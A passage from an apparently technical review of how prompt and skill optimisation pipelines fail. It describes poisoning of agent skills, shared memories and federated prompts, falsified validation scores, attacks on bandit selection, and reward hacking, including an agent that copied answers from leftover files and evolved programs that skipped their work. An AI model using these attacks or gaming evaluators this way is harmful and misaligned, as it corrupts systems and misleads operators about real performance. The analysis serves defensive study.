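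All of these runs used DeepSeek V4 Flash. The abstract reports only the 95.7%, the highest of the six results. With GPT-5.5, the success rates ranged from 17.2% to 52.3%. The HANS accuracies are also a poor measure of performance on ordinary work, because the researchers tested only sentence pairs on which the habit gives the wrong answer.

The attacker in this experiment is much more powerful than a customer, since it chooses all 15 records and attaches notes to them. An employee or a data supplier could do this. The results are better evidence that an optimiser can draw a harmful rule from correct work than that an outsider could make it do so.

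Zhang and colleagues also measured *adoption*, the share of tasks on which the agent showed signs of using the skill. With Trace2Skill, the agent used the skill on 98.6% of PAWS tasks even without an attack. One competing attack had an adoption rate of 98.1% but a success rate of 6.2%. An agent can therefore rely heavily on a poisoned skill and still give the right answers.

That competing attack adapts one from *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026). In the original, the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that reflects on past conversations and saves lessons to a memory shared across sessions. The attacker sends unusual problems with correct solutions whose methods rarely work on normal problems. The messages also describe severe consequences if the agent doesn't use the method. The agent can verify that the solution is correct, and the threatened consequences push it to save the method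 as a general, high-priority rule.

With GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 40.3% on maths problems and from 87.1% to 42.9% on medical ones. On tasks with software tools, it fell only from 98.3% to 86.8%, but the average number of steps rose from 1.2 to 2.9. An operator who watched only accuracy might miss most of the damage on the tool tasks, because the agent would still usually finish the job.

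Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be more vulnerable, but their results are mixed. GPT-5.4 fell from 98.9% to 28.6% on maths, a larger drop than GPT-4o's. It held up better than GPT-4o on the medical questions, where it fell from 93.1% to 69.4%, and on the tool tasks. GPT-5.4 also ran in a different agent framework, OpenClaw, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

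The attack worked much less well when Zhang and colleagues adapted it to skill files. Across six combinations of task and optimiser, its success rate was at most 20.5%, and accuracy never fell by more than 15 points. This is only moderate evidence that the original attack depends on the kind of memory it targeted, because researchers who adapt a rival's attack may not make it as effective as it could be.

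### Replications that mostly failed

For comparison, Koh and colleagues repeated the query-only attack in their spreadsheet experiment, using the same optimiser, SkillOpt. The attack failed, and the finished skills never produced the attacker's text.

The optimiser did detect the pattern, and general versions of the rule appeared in candidate skills in all three runs. One remained in a finished skill. But the agent never acted on the rule, so a study that counted only rules written into skills might have reported that the poisoning had succeeded. The three skills completed 81 of 120 clean tasks, compared with 88 for skills from unpoisoned runs, a difference of about one standard error.

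In the original query-only study, the attack on SkillOpt had succeeded on 31.7% to 61.7% of triggered spreadsheet tasks, depending on the model. Several differences might explain the gap:

- Half of the original study's records were poisoned, compared with a quarter of the tasks in the replication.
- Koh and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna.
- In the original, each test task supplied the code that the agent had to write into the workbook. In the replication, the skill had to store the exact phrase, and SkillOpt's instructions discourage the optimiser from keeping such details.
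- Koh and colleagues ran the final tests in an isolated workspace, which ruled out leaks from experiment files.

Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. Lin, Wu and colleagues' attack through task instructions worked on every triggered spreadsheet task against their version of SkillOpt. The available results for this kind of attack on spreadsheets range from 0% to 100%, so an operator cannot reliably predict how well it would work on a particular pipeline.

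In a pilot study, Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks, one by Ying and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues, on two optimisers, with nine attempts per combination. Only 3 of the 36 attempts put the complete behaviour the attacker wanted into a skill. The optimisers rejected 24 attempts as unsafe and kept only part of the behaviour in the other nine. Trace2Skill rejected all nine attempts with Chen and colleagues' attack, which had succeeded in 61.5% of Chen and colleagues' own runs on Trace2Skill.

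Yet in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the same attack had a success rate of 93.6% on PAWS with Trace2Skill. They had adapted every attack in that experiment to promote their own harmless-looking habits, which may explain the contrast. If so, an attack's success depends heavily on whether the behaviour looks dangerous to the model that reads the records, and a bad reasoning habit would succeed more easily than an instruction to send out passwords.

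### Poisoning a prompt that several parties share

Shared, or *federated*, prompt optimisation suits organisations that cannot pool their data, such as hospitals with confidential medical questions. Each participant sends the server only its revised prompt. A model on the server merges the prompts, usually by summarising them, and everyone starts the next round from the merged prompt.

A malicious participant can write anything into its own prompt, so it doesn't have to trick an agent first. But the summary may drop the bad instruction, and in the next round the honest participants remove whatever lowers their accuracy.

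Liao and colleagues designed an attack called CPInj to survive both steps, and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. The malicious participant runs TextGrad like everyone else, but with critics that steer the optimisation towards a prompt that causes a plausible mistake, keeps the instruction behind that mistake prominent through rewriting, and resembles a normal prompt.

The standard experiment had three participants, one of them malicious, and lasted three rounds. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the attack reduced accuracy from 72% to 17% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 71% to 51% with GPT-4o. PubMedQA answers are yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would score about 33%. Gemini's score of 17% suggests that it was following an instruction to answer incorrectly, rather than just using a less helpful prompt.

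PubMedQA showed some of the largest effects. Across the 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks, the median fall was 18 points. On competition maths problems, CPInj reduced GPT-4o's score by only three points, from 67% to 64%, and Qwen3-32B's by four. PAIR, an older method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt until it works, was more effective there, reducing GPT-4o's score to 45%.

The attack was hard to confine to its target. In one test, the malicious participant wanted the model to answer "unknown" only to questions about one group of people. The model did so on 26.1% of those questions, but also on 31.6% of the others, up from none.

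One malicious participant in three is a large share, and Liao and colleagues call it a stress test. They also tested one in 15 on PubMedQA, using the smaller model GPT-4o-mini. The attack still lowered accuracy, but by less, because the honest prompts diluted it.

#### Detectors and a merge that cleans the prompt

Liao and colleagues tested four detectors for filtering out suspicious prompts before the merge. One is a general language model that classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe, and the others are the specialised tools DataSentinel, Attention Tracker and PromptGuard. The team also designed a defence, APAgg, which changes the merge itself. It first replaces flagged prompts with the current shared prompt. A model then compares the merged wording with the original task description over several steps, keeps instructions that help with the task and removes hidden aims.

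| PubMedQA accuracy | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71% | 72% | 81% |
| Attack without a defence | 51% | 17% | 18% |
| General model as detector | 62% | 40% | 71% |
| DataSentinel | 64% | 43% | 57% |
| Attention Tracker | 57% | 39% | 68% |
| PromptGuard | 51% | 28% | 74% |
| APAgg | 72% | 47% | 76% |

The detectors helped in most of these cases, but none was reliably the best. PromptGuard recovered most of the loss with Qwen3-32B and none of it with GPT-4o. Across all five benchmarks, accuracy was lower with a detector than with no defence in at least 16 of 60 combinations. If a detector removes an honest participant's prompt and keeps the malicious one, the attacker's share of the merge rises from a third to a half. This could explain some of the 16 cases, and some are probably due to chance.

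APAgg did better overall, reducing the average loss over the 15 combinations from 22 points to 6. It restored GPT-4o's PubMedQA score completely but left Gemini's 25 points below its score without an attack. On olympiad-style maths problems it barely helped GPT-4o, which scored 45% without an attack, 21% under attack and 22% under attack with APAgg. It may also remove useful instructions. Under a much weaker attack on the same problems, GPT-4o scored 49% without APAgg and 17% with it.

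The defence is also weaker against an attacker who knows about it. When Liao and colleagues added surviving the cleaning step to the attack's goals, GPT-4o's PubMedQA score with APAgg fell from 72% to 49%, slightly below the 51% with no defence. On the other four benchmarks, the same change lowered scores by between one and six points.

#### How much of this is noise?

The scores are whole percentages, which suggests 100 test questions per benchmark. A score near 70% would then have a standard error of about 4.6 points, so falls of three or four points on the competition maths problems are not evidence of an effect. A fall from 72% to 17% is too large to be explained by sampling error.

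Variation between runs is a bigger problem. When Liao and colleagues varied the number of rounds on PubMedQA with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy under attack was 59% after three rounds, 21% after five and 60% after ten, compared with 75%, 77% and 77% without an attack. With three, five and ten local steps per round, accuracy under attack was 59%, 35% and 68%. They suggest that a medium-length process amplifies the malicious instruction and a longer one dilutes it. That is possible, but the same numbers could also occur if the instruction survives only some merges.

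Small changes to the attack had equally large effects. Giving all its goals equal weight left accuracy at 75%, the same as with no attack, while emphasising persistence reduced it to 14%. Dropping any one of the six goals weakened the attack, which Liao and colleagues take as a sign that each contributes. But an attack with only the two goals aimed directly at causing mistakes reduced accuracy to 35%, compared with 59% for the full attack.

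Ordinary optimisation was fairly stable in these tests, with scores between 71% and 77%, so the instability seems to come from the attack. A single attacked or defended run is therefore a poor guide to the average outcome. APAgg beat the undefended result in 14 of the 15 combinations, so its overall advantage is unlikely to be luck, but the ranking of the four detectors on any one benchmark could easily change in a rerun.

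## How many false scores does it take to change which candidate wins?

A validation gate compares two totals, so the number of false scores an attacker needs depends on how far apart the totals are. Suppose the gate uses 100 pass-or-fail items, the incumbent passes 70 and the candidate passes 68. If the gate accepts only a higher total, the attacker needs three false passes to raise the candidate to 71, because two would only produce a tie.

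If the incumbent scores 70 and the candidate 68, an attacker who can change reference answers needs to falsify only two of them to make the candidate win. Each false answer matches the candidate's wrong output on an item the incumbent answered correctly, so the candidate gains a point and the incumbent loses one. After two such changes, the candidate leads 70 to 68.

In general, let $d$ be the number of items by which the candidate trails, and let $m$ be any extra margin that the gate demands. The attacker needs

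$$k_1 = d + m + 1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad k_2 = \left\lfloor \frac{d+m}{2} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

where $k_1$ counts false passes for the candidate alone and $k_2$ counts items that move both scores, if enough of those exist. SkillOpt's gate has $m = 0$. A five-item margin would raise the cost in this example from three false passes to eight, or from two false answers to four.

These are minimum numbers for an attacker who knows which items matter. Someone inside the scoring service can look at the outputs first, but a contractor who labels data in advance can't. In the refund shop, the better prompt won 17 to 14 because it fixed four messages and broke one. Reversing the labels of two of the four fixed messages would make it lose 16 to 15. But a contractor who labelled a random 10% of the messages would have only about a 5% chance of labelling two or more of those four.

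Random errors are much less useful to an attacker than targeted ones. If a random share $f$ of the labels in a two-label task is wrong, the expected gap between two prompts shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2f$, so 10% random errors reduce an expected two-point lead to 1.6 points. A trigger lets the attacker target the errors, which is why ten false answers in 100 were enough in Koh and colleagues' experiment.

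### How much of a winning score is luck?

Search makes small amounts of tampering hard to see. Take 20 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 0.70, and score each on its own random set of 100 items. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth:

$$0.70 + 1.87\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}} \approx 0.785.$$

The winner looks more than eight points better than it is, although no candidate is better than any other.

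Pipelines normally score candidates on the same items, which helps. An unusually easy set raises all the scores together, and as Wahi points out, adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Two prompts can be separated only by items on which their results differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use this to calculate the standard error of a measured difference:

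$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q - \Delta^2}{n}},$$

where $q$ is the share of items with different results, $\Delta$ is the true difference in accuracy and $n$ is the number of items. If any two of the 20 candidates differ on 10% of items, the winner's expected score falls from 0.785 to about 0.74.

A four-point difference due to chance is still larger than the effect of the three false passes in the first example. Suppose two prompts have long-run accuracies of 70% and 68% and differ on 10% of items. The worse prompt would win on about 21% of validation sets without any tampering, by a normal approximation. Three false passes in its favour would raise that to about 56%. In both cases, the operator sees a candidate that won by a few points.

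Chance can inflate validation scores in real runs enough to hide tampering. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for 20 generations. The final validation score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 validation items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. With 16 validation items, GEPA's reported gain on sorting bank customers' questions was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

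In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran SkillOpt on maths problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 50 validation items. The validation score rose by 6.0 points over 20 gate decisions, but the resulting skill gained only 0.4 points on the held-out test. In a simulation in which no candidate was truly better, the best of 20 typically appeared to gain 6.2 points. In *PACE* (2026), 30% to 100% of the edits accepted by a simple keep-if-better rule brought no improvement on a larger audit set.

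A lucky or falsified score can also keep the incumbent in place. If the incumbent's stored score is four points too high, a later candidate must be more than four points better to win, unless the same error raises the later candidate's score too. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it but do not isolate it as a cause.

### Optimisers that test promising prompts more often

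Some optimisers save money by running fewer tests on prompts with low early scores. They treat prompt selection as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several machines, or arms, to play without knowing their average payouts. In prompt search, each arm is a prompt, and each play scores that prompt on a task.

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes ProTeGi, which uses bandit methods to choose among rewritten prompts. One of these methods, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each prompt's average score and tests the prompt with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as a prompt is tested more. At 50 evaluations per prompt, UCB scored 0.85 on jailbreak detection, compared with 0.77 when every prompt was tested equally. In *Efficient Prompt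 Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that UCB is unsuitable because it tries to do well throughout the search, when only the final choice matters. Their system, TRIPLE, uses methods for finding the best prompt within a fixed number of evaluations. One is sequential halving, which tests the surviving prompts equally in each phase and then drops the worse half.

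Early scores have a lot of influence in such a scheme. With 32 prompts and 1,600 evaluations, sequential halving has five phases of 320 evaluations, so each prompt gets only ten tests in the first phase. If the best prompt has a true accuracy of 0.75 and the others 0.70, an attacker who inserts three false failures in that phase, out of 1,600 scores overall, will usually eliminate the best prompt for good.

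#### A cheap attack on standard bandit algorithms

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker can make standard bandit algorithms choose an inferior arm in almost every round, while the total size of the changes to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The attacker leaves that arm's rewards alone and lowers the reward whenever the algorithm tries a different arm. The algorithm soon tries the other arms very rarely, so the attacker has few rewards left to change. Raising the inferior arm's rewards instead would require a much larger total change, because the attacker would have to alter the reward in nearly every round.

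The proof covers UCB and ε-greedy, which usually picks the arm with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. In a two-arm simulation, ε-greedy chose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without the attack.

The attacker must see each choice and reward and change the reward before the algorithm receives it, but doesn't need to know the arms' true averages. The proof also assumes that the attacker knows how noisy the rewards are and can change them by any amount. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduced the total tampering needed against UCB to the order of the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) considers a weaker attacker, who can't alter genuine rewards and can only add fake records of limited size. The total tampering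 needed still grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The logarithm matters little for prompt search, because a search may involve only a few thousand evaluations, new candidates keep arriving, and a pass-or-fail score can fall by at most one point. But it still takes only a few false scores to make a rival look bad early, because the algorithm then stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

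#### Algorithms that tolerate some corruption

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) runs several copies of an elimination algorithm at different speeds. The slower copies can override the faster ones, and they receive only a random fraction of the rounds, so they see only a fraction of the false rewards. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives a simpler algorithm with a better guarantee. It never drops an arm permanently, and it bases each phase only on results from the previous one, so an early false score cannot do lasting damage. The extra loss from false scores is at most proportional to the number of arms times the total corruption.

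The closest match to prompt selection is by Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2020), in *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking*, who study the choice of a single best arm when all scores lie between 0 and 1. Let $L$ be the number of arms and $\Delta$ the gap between the best two. They prove that sequential halving can fail at least half the time once the average corruption per evaluation exceeds

$$\frac{2\Delta}{L \log_2 L}.$$

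For 32 prompts and a gap of 0.05, that is one false result in 1,600 evaluations, although the proof applies only to sufficiently long searches. The paper's own algorithm randomly picks which remaining candidate to test next, and it tolerates roughly $L$ times as much corruption. No algorithm can be reliable once the average corruption exceeds $2\Delta$, or 0.10 in this example.

All three defences rely on randomness and assume that the attacker chooses the false rewards before learning which arm the algorithm will test. This assumption fits an attacker who corrupts reference answers in advance. But an intruder at a scoring service sees each output before scoring it and may be able to tell which prompt produced it, so random testing would offer much less protection. None of the three papers tested its algorithm on prompts.

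An operator could still use the ideas with little extra work by retesting some rejected prompts, choosing the test order at random and giving old scores less weight.

### One inflated score can have many descendants

In evolutionary search, a false score affects more than one decision, because high scorers become parents. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, used OpenEvolve's standard settings, which divide the programs into five populations (islands) of at most five programs each. The search takes 70% of parents from the top 20% by score, which is one program on a full island. A program that ranked first because of an inflated score would therefore produce about 70% of its island's new programs. The search copies the top scorers to neighbouring islands after every 50 new programs, so a program that stayed on top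 could reach all five islands within 100 new programs.

The harm depends on where the error came from. If someone falsified one stored score, the evaluator still scores that program's children correctly, and the main harm is that the search keeps building on a mediocre parent. If the program exploits a fault in the evaluator, its children can inherit the exploit and score highly too.

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one inflated score can make the rest of a search effectively meaningless, but their own results show less damage. Without a check for cheating, runs with GPT-5.2-codex recorded scores above ten billion on a circle-packing problem where a good valid score is about 2.636. Those runs also found valid solutions scoring 2.63599, equal to the best result with the check switched on. There were only two runs per setting, and the valid solutions may have appeared before the false scores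 began to dominate the search.

In GEPA, one false pass on a validation task that every other prompt fails can make a prompt eligible to be a parent, because a prompt only has to be unbeaten on a single task. Winning the whole search is harder, because GEPA returns the prompt with the best score on the full validation set, as Giummarra and colleagues explain. Even if the falsely scored prompt doesn't win, prompts derived from it may carry its instructions into the final version.

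### Remedies for noise often fail against an attacker

| Remedy | Against noise | Against a consistent attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Larger validation set | Error shrinks with the square root of the size | Helps if the attacker controls a fixed number of items, but not if they control a fixed share |
| Scoring each item several times | Averages out variation in the model's answers and the judge's marks | No help with a false reference answer, which is wrong every time |
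| Median of several scorers | Removes occasional extreme scores | Works if most of the scorers are honest and do not share a weakness |
| Fresh items from the same source | Removes luck left over from earlier selection | No help if the same share of items is false |
| Fresh items from a trusted source | Removes luck left over from earlier selection | Can expose the false advantage, if there are enough items |

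A larger validation set can make a consistent attack more reliable. Suppose false answers on 2% of items raise the candidate's score and lower the incumbent's, so that a candidate two points worse appears two points better. If the prompts differ on 10% of items, the worse candidate wins about 68% of the time with 100 items and practically always with 10,000. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) makes the general point that if an attacker replaces a fixed share of an arm's rewards (here, a prompt's scores), even infinitely many samples cannot reveal its true average.

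The median of 100 pass-or-fail results is a pass whether a prompt passes 68 items or 70, so a median across items can't distinguish the two prompts. An operator has to take the median across several scorers of the same answer instead, but judges built on similar models may all give the same text a false score.

Stricter acceptance tests guard against chance differences in scores, but they also reject some real improvements. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 items on a question-classification task, requiring a standard significance test yielded 7 to 12 points less real improvement than keeping whichever candidate scored better. An attacker who consistently favours one candidate can still get it past such a test, because the false advantage looks the same as a real one.

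Fresh data is better for checking a result than for steering the search. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew a new validation set every generation, the final result did not improve. Choosing a candidate on half the items and confirming it on the other half did slightly worse than the simple rule, though the difference could be chance. But when they scored the first and last prompts on 64 items the search had never used, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still large enough to hide a three-point falsification. They estimate that measuring gains of a few points takes a few hundred items. All of these would have to come from someone the attacker cannot influence.

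## What happens when the search exploits a faulty evaluator?

A pipeline can adopt a bad candidate without any tampering if its evaluator sometimes gives high marks to bad work. Suppose one candidate in a hundred triggers a fault that earns it full marks. An operator who tries a handful of prompts by hand will probably never see the fault, but a search that tries 100 candidates has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). The gate will then accept that candidate because no correctly scored candidate gets as high a score.

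The score goes up because of a fault in the evaluator, while the work gets no better. Researchers call this reward hacking. Despite the name, it doesn't require intent, and even a loop that makes random edits and keeps the highest scorers will do it.

### The gap between the score and the task

Wahi's framework for comparing optimisation methods separates two quantities. The *true reward* $R(x, y)$ is how well output $y$ really does task $x$, and the *proxy score* $\hat{R}(x, y)$ is what the evaluator gives it. Let $\pi$ stand for the system's behaviour, meaning how likely it is to produce each output. If $J(\pi)$ is the average true reward and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ the average proxy score, the proxy gap is

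$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

If a judge passes 85% of a refund agent's replies but only 70% deserve to pass, the measured reward exceeds the true reward by 0.15. Operators can't observe the true reward directly, so they estimate it from expert review or independent tests, which can also be wrong.

The gap does harm when the evaluator overrates some outputs more than others. Wahi illustrates this with an invented system that has five possible outputs. The rarest appears once in 200 draws and has a true reward of only 0.10, but the evaluator gives it the maximum score. The system uses best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The averages below follow from the numbers in the example.

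| Outputs drawn | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.290 |
| 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

Search more than doubles the true reward at first, but by 100 draws the system does worse than with no search. The proxy score never falls, so an operator who watches only that score cannot tell when to stop.

### How far can selection move a system?

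A natural way to limit the damage is to restrict how far the search can move the system from its starting behaviour. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the new system's outputs.

For best-of-$n$, this divergence has a simple limit. Rank the starting system's outputs by score on a scale $u$ from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Keeping the best of $n$ draws makes an output at position $u$ about $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, and the average logarithm of that factor is

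$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Earlier papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in another way. The formula is nearly exact when each possible output has a low probability. With two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula gives 3.6 at 100 draws and keeps growing with more draws.

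The bound grows slowly, from 1.4 at ten draws to 5.9 at a thousand, which makes selection look like a gentle method. Wahi uses a standard inequality to convert the divergence into a limit on the proxy gap. If the evaluator's error always lies within a range of width $M$, then

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}}{2}},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting behaviour. Take an evaluator that can overrate an output by up to one point on a zero-to-one scale and never underrates one, so that $M = 1$. The gap can then grow by at most 0.31 with two draws and 0.84 with ten. From 20 draws onwards the limit is above 1, and the gap could not grow by more than 1 anyway. The guarantee is therefore empty for any search of realistic size, such as the run at Klarna that went through nearly 6,000 programs.

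The bound also doesn't apply to prompts in the way an operator would want. If a pipeline draws $n$ candidate prompts independently and keeps the best, the bound limits how far its choice departs from the optimiser's usual proposals. It doesn't limit how far the target model's answers depart from those under the old prompt, and one added sentence can change nearly all of them. Wahi similarly argues that edit budgets restrict the text, but only testing the model's behaviour shows what effect the text has.

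#### A small move can be worse than a large one

Even a perfect measure of how far each method moves from its starting point would not rank the methods by risk, because the evaluator's mistakes may be close to that point. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the evaluator wrongly gives full marks to the second.

| Behaviour | Probabilities of the three outputs | Distance from the start | Proxy gap |
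|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Large move | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Small move | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The large move goes about 20 times as far and makes the gap smaller, because it takes probability away from the overrated output.

The same lesson applies to prompt editing in the five-output system. As a rough stand-in for changing a prompt, Wahi included a restricted method that can shift probabilities only in one direction and by a limited amount. The restriction helped when the evaluator overrated the rarest output, and the method ended with a true reward of 0.603. Wahi then moved the fault to the most common output, which was worthless but which the evaluator scored at 0.90. This time the restricted method ended with a proxy score of 0.870 and a true reward of 0.042. These results are calculated from invented numbers, so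 they can refute a general ranking of methods but cannot show how often real prompts behave like either case.

If one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its worst possible gap is always at least as large, though its search may not find that worst case.

### Failures in a production pipeline

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running prompt optimisation in production, mostly on contracts and compliance documents, with one set of tasks on code quality. The account sorts the failures into four classes by where the fault lay. (Wahi counts eleven failures, although the list has twelve entries.)

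| Class | Where the fault lay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | The judge model's opinions | The judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to code that never released its memory, and a human expert gave 1 |
| Harness and metric failures | The software around the judge | A parser replaced unreadable output with an average score |
| Ground-truth errors | The reference answers | A bug labelled a defective contract as compliant |
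| Reward hacking | The response of the agent or optimiser | An agent copied answers from files left in its workspace |

The evidence comes from one author working with one family of models, and outsiders cannot repeat the runs because the systems are private. The ten test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, most suites had fewer than 20, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The results show that these failures happen, but the data are too limited to estimate how often. The framework paper uses the same incidents for its production examples, so it is not independent evidence.

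#### A prompt with no instructions wins

In an early version of the code-quality loop, a judge model rated code from 1 to 5, and the optimiser rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One candidate prompt replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, so the judge returned text without any ratings. The parser failed on this text and silently entered a 3 for every quality. These default ratings reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate promoted the candidate.

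A judge that always gives 3 can win because scores near the middle keep the average error low. If the experts give three programs 2, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 4, 5 and 4, that judge is off by 1.33 on average, whereas a constant 3 is off by 0.67. A constant score can't distinguish good code from bad, and a metric that checked whether the judge ranked programs correctly would have shown this.

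Wahi gives conflicting accounts of how the incident was caught, though the incident's mechanism is clear either way. One passage credits a human audit alone, while a later table lists the incident among the rejections made by automatic checks.

Another edit changed the output from a single record to a list, which crashed the scoring script. The candidate could then score zero and lose its place in the search, even though its classifications were correct.

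#### A wrong label removes a correct rule

The reference answers in the compliance suites came from human reviews. A script labelled each review by searching for a particular string and recorded "no violation" if the string was missing, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. As a result, the script labelled an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses as compliant.

The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the evaluator marked the report as a false alarm. When asked to fix this apparent failure, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The mislabelled shoe-size request in the refund shop could cause the same kind of damage.

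#### Answers left in the workspace

Some agents could read files during tests, and their workspace still held results from earlier evaluations. They listed the directory, opened the result files, found the expected answer for the current case and returned it word for word. On a suite of 47 contract cases, the score fell from 100% to 68.1% (32 cases) once the old files were deleted and the file tools removed. Across six suites, the affected runs all scored 100%, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

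The agent clearly cheated. One of the 47 cases mistakenly required it to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, and an agent that only read the contract would have had no reason to do so. But 68.1% may understate what the agent could do without cheating, because the clean runs removed its tools as well as the leaked answers. Wahi reports that in one tool-free baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt told the agent to read a reference file first, and all four passed after the prompt was changed. A better comparison would have deleted the old results and left the tools in place.

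A score of 100% also ends the search. If every candidate can look up the answers, they all get the same score, which gives the optimiser no information about how well each one handles contracts.

#### The judge's favourite words

In the compliance suites, a judge model compared the agent's written reasons with a reviewer's. The judge favoured certain standard terms, so the optimiser produced an instruction to open every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

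Nobody had told the optimiser about the judge's preference. The feedback was enough, since explanations with the right vocabulary kept passing.

The two percentages apparently come from different numbers of cases. Each compliance suite had at most 19 cases, so 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. A jump from 3 of 13 to 12 of 15 would still be hard to attribute to chance. The claim that precision stayed the same is weaker, because a modest improvement could easily fail to show up in a suite this small.

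#### Rewriting the judge did not help much

Wahi also tried to repair the code-quality judge by improving its instructions. The first version matched the reference score on 25 of 54 code directories. After four rewrites with tighter definitions and extra checks, it matched on 23. The judge matched on 28 after Wahi changed the output format so that it gave its reasons before its score.

Wahi reports a gain of 9.3 percentage points from the last step, which is correct relative to the version just before it. Compared with the original judge, the gain is three directories out of 54, in one run. A model also produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54. The four failed rewrites are a fair reason not to assume that better wording will fix a judge, but the evidence for changing the order is weak.

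### Programs that skipped the work

Program search gives the optimiser more ways to fail, because a candidate can change what it passes to the evaluator as well as how it solves the problem. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) documents two such failures in OpenEvolve in unusual detail.

When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a memory called the KV cache. An eviction policy saves memory by discarding the less important tokens. Poudel and colleagues searched for a better policy and scored each candidate by how well the model still answered questions about long texts. In the final tests, a policy had to discard 88% of the tokens.

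Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored with its full cache. This looked suspicious, so the researchers checked which tokens the policies kept and found that they had kept all of them. The original program sorted the tokens by importance and returned the top ones, but an edit had removed the selection step, so the program returned the whole sorted list. The evaluator did not detect this because it measured the quality of the answers and did not count the tokens.

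With that line restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. Most of the existing methods the team tested scored between 65 and 71, so one of the high-scoring policies was actually mediocre and the other was very bad. Dropping the end of a line is an ordinary mistake, but it came to dominate these runs because an evaluator that measures only the benefit of a trade-off will always give a higher score to a program that ignores the downside.

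#### An edit boundary that nobody enforced

Comments in OpenEvolve programs mark the start and end of the code that the model can modify, according to Wang and colleagues, whose ThetaEvolve builds on OpenEvolve. For a longer run of 1,500 rounds, Poudel and colleagues put the scoring formula inside the marked block and the code that selects tokens outside it.

By round 1,073, the best program did not exploit the evaluator and scored 90.7, within about half a point of the team's best policy. At round 1,264, a new best program scored 95.6, again about the same as no compression. The search had rewritten the selection code outside the markers and dropped the same part of the same line as before.

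The markers around the editable code were only comments. The standard instructions to the model did not mention them, and OpenEvolve accepted edits anywhere in the file. Earlier in the run, an edit outside the markers had cut a data structure from 22 fields to 5. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting such edits, which they estimate would take about ten lines of code. They also propose telling the model about the rule and checking the length of the output.

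Of these, the length check matters most because it would have stopped both failures, while an enforced boundary would have stopped only the later one. The boundary is still worth having because an operator cannot list every property that a rewritten program might violate.

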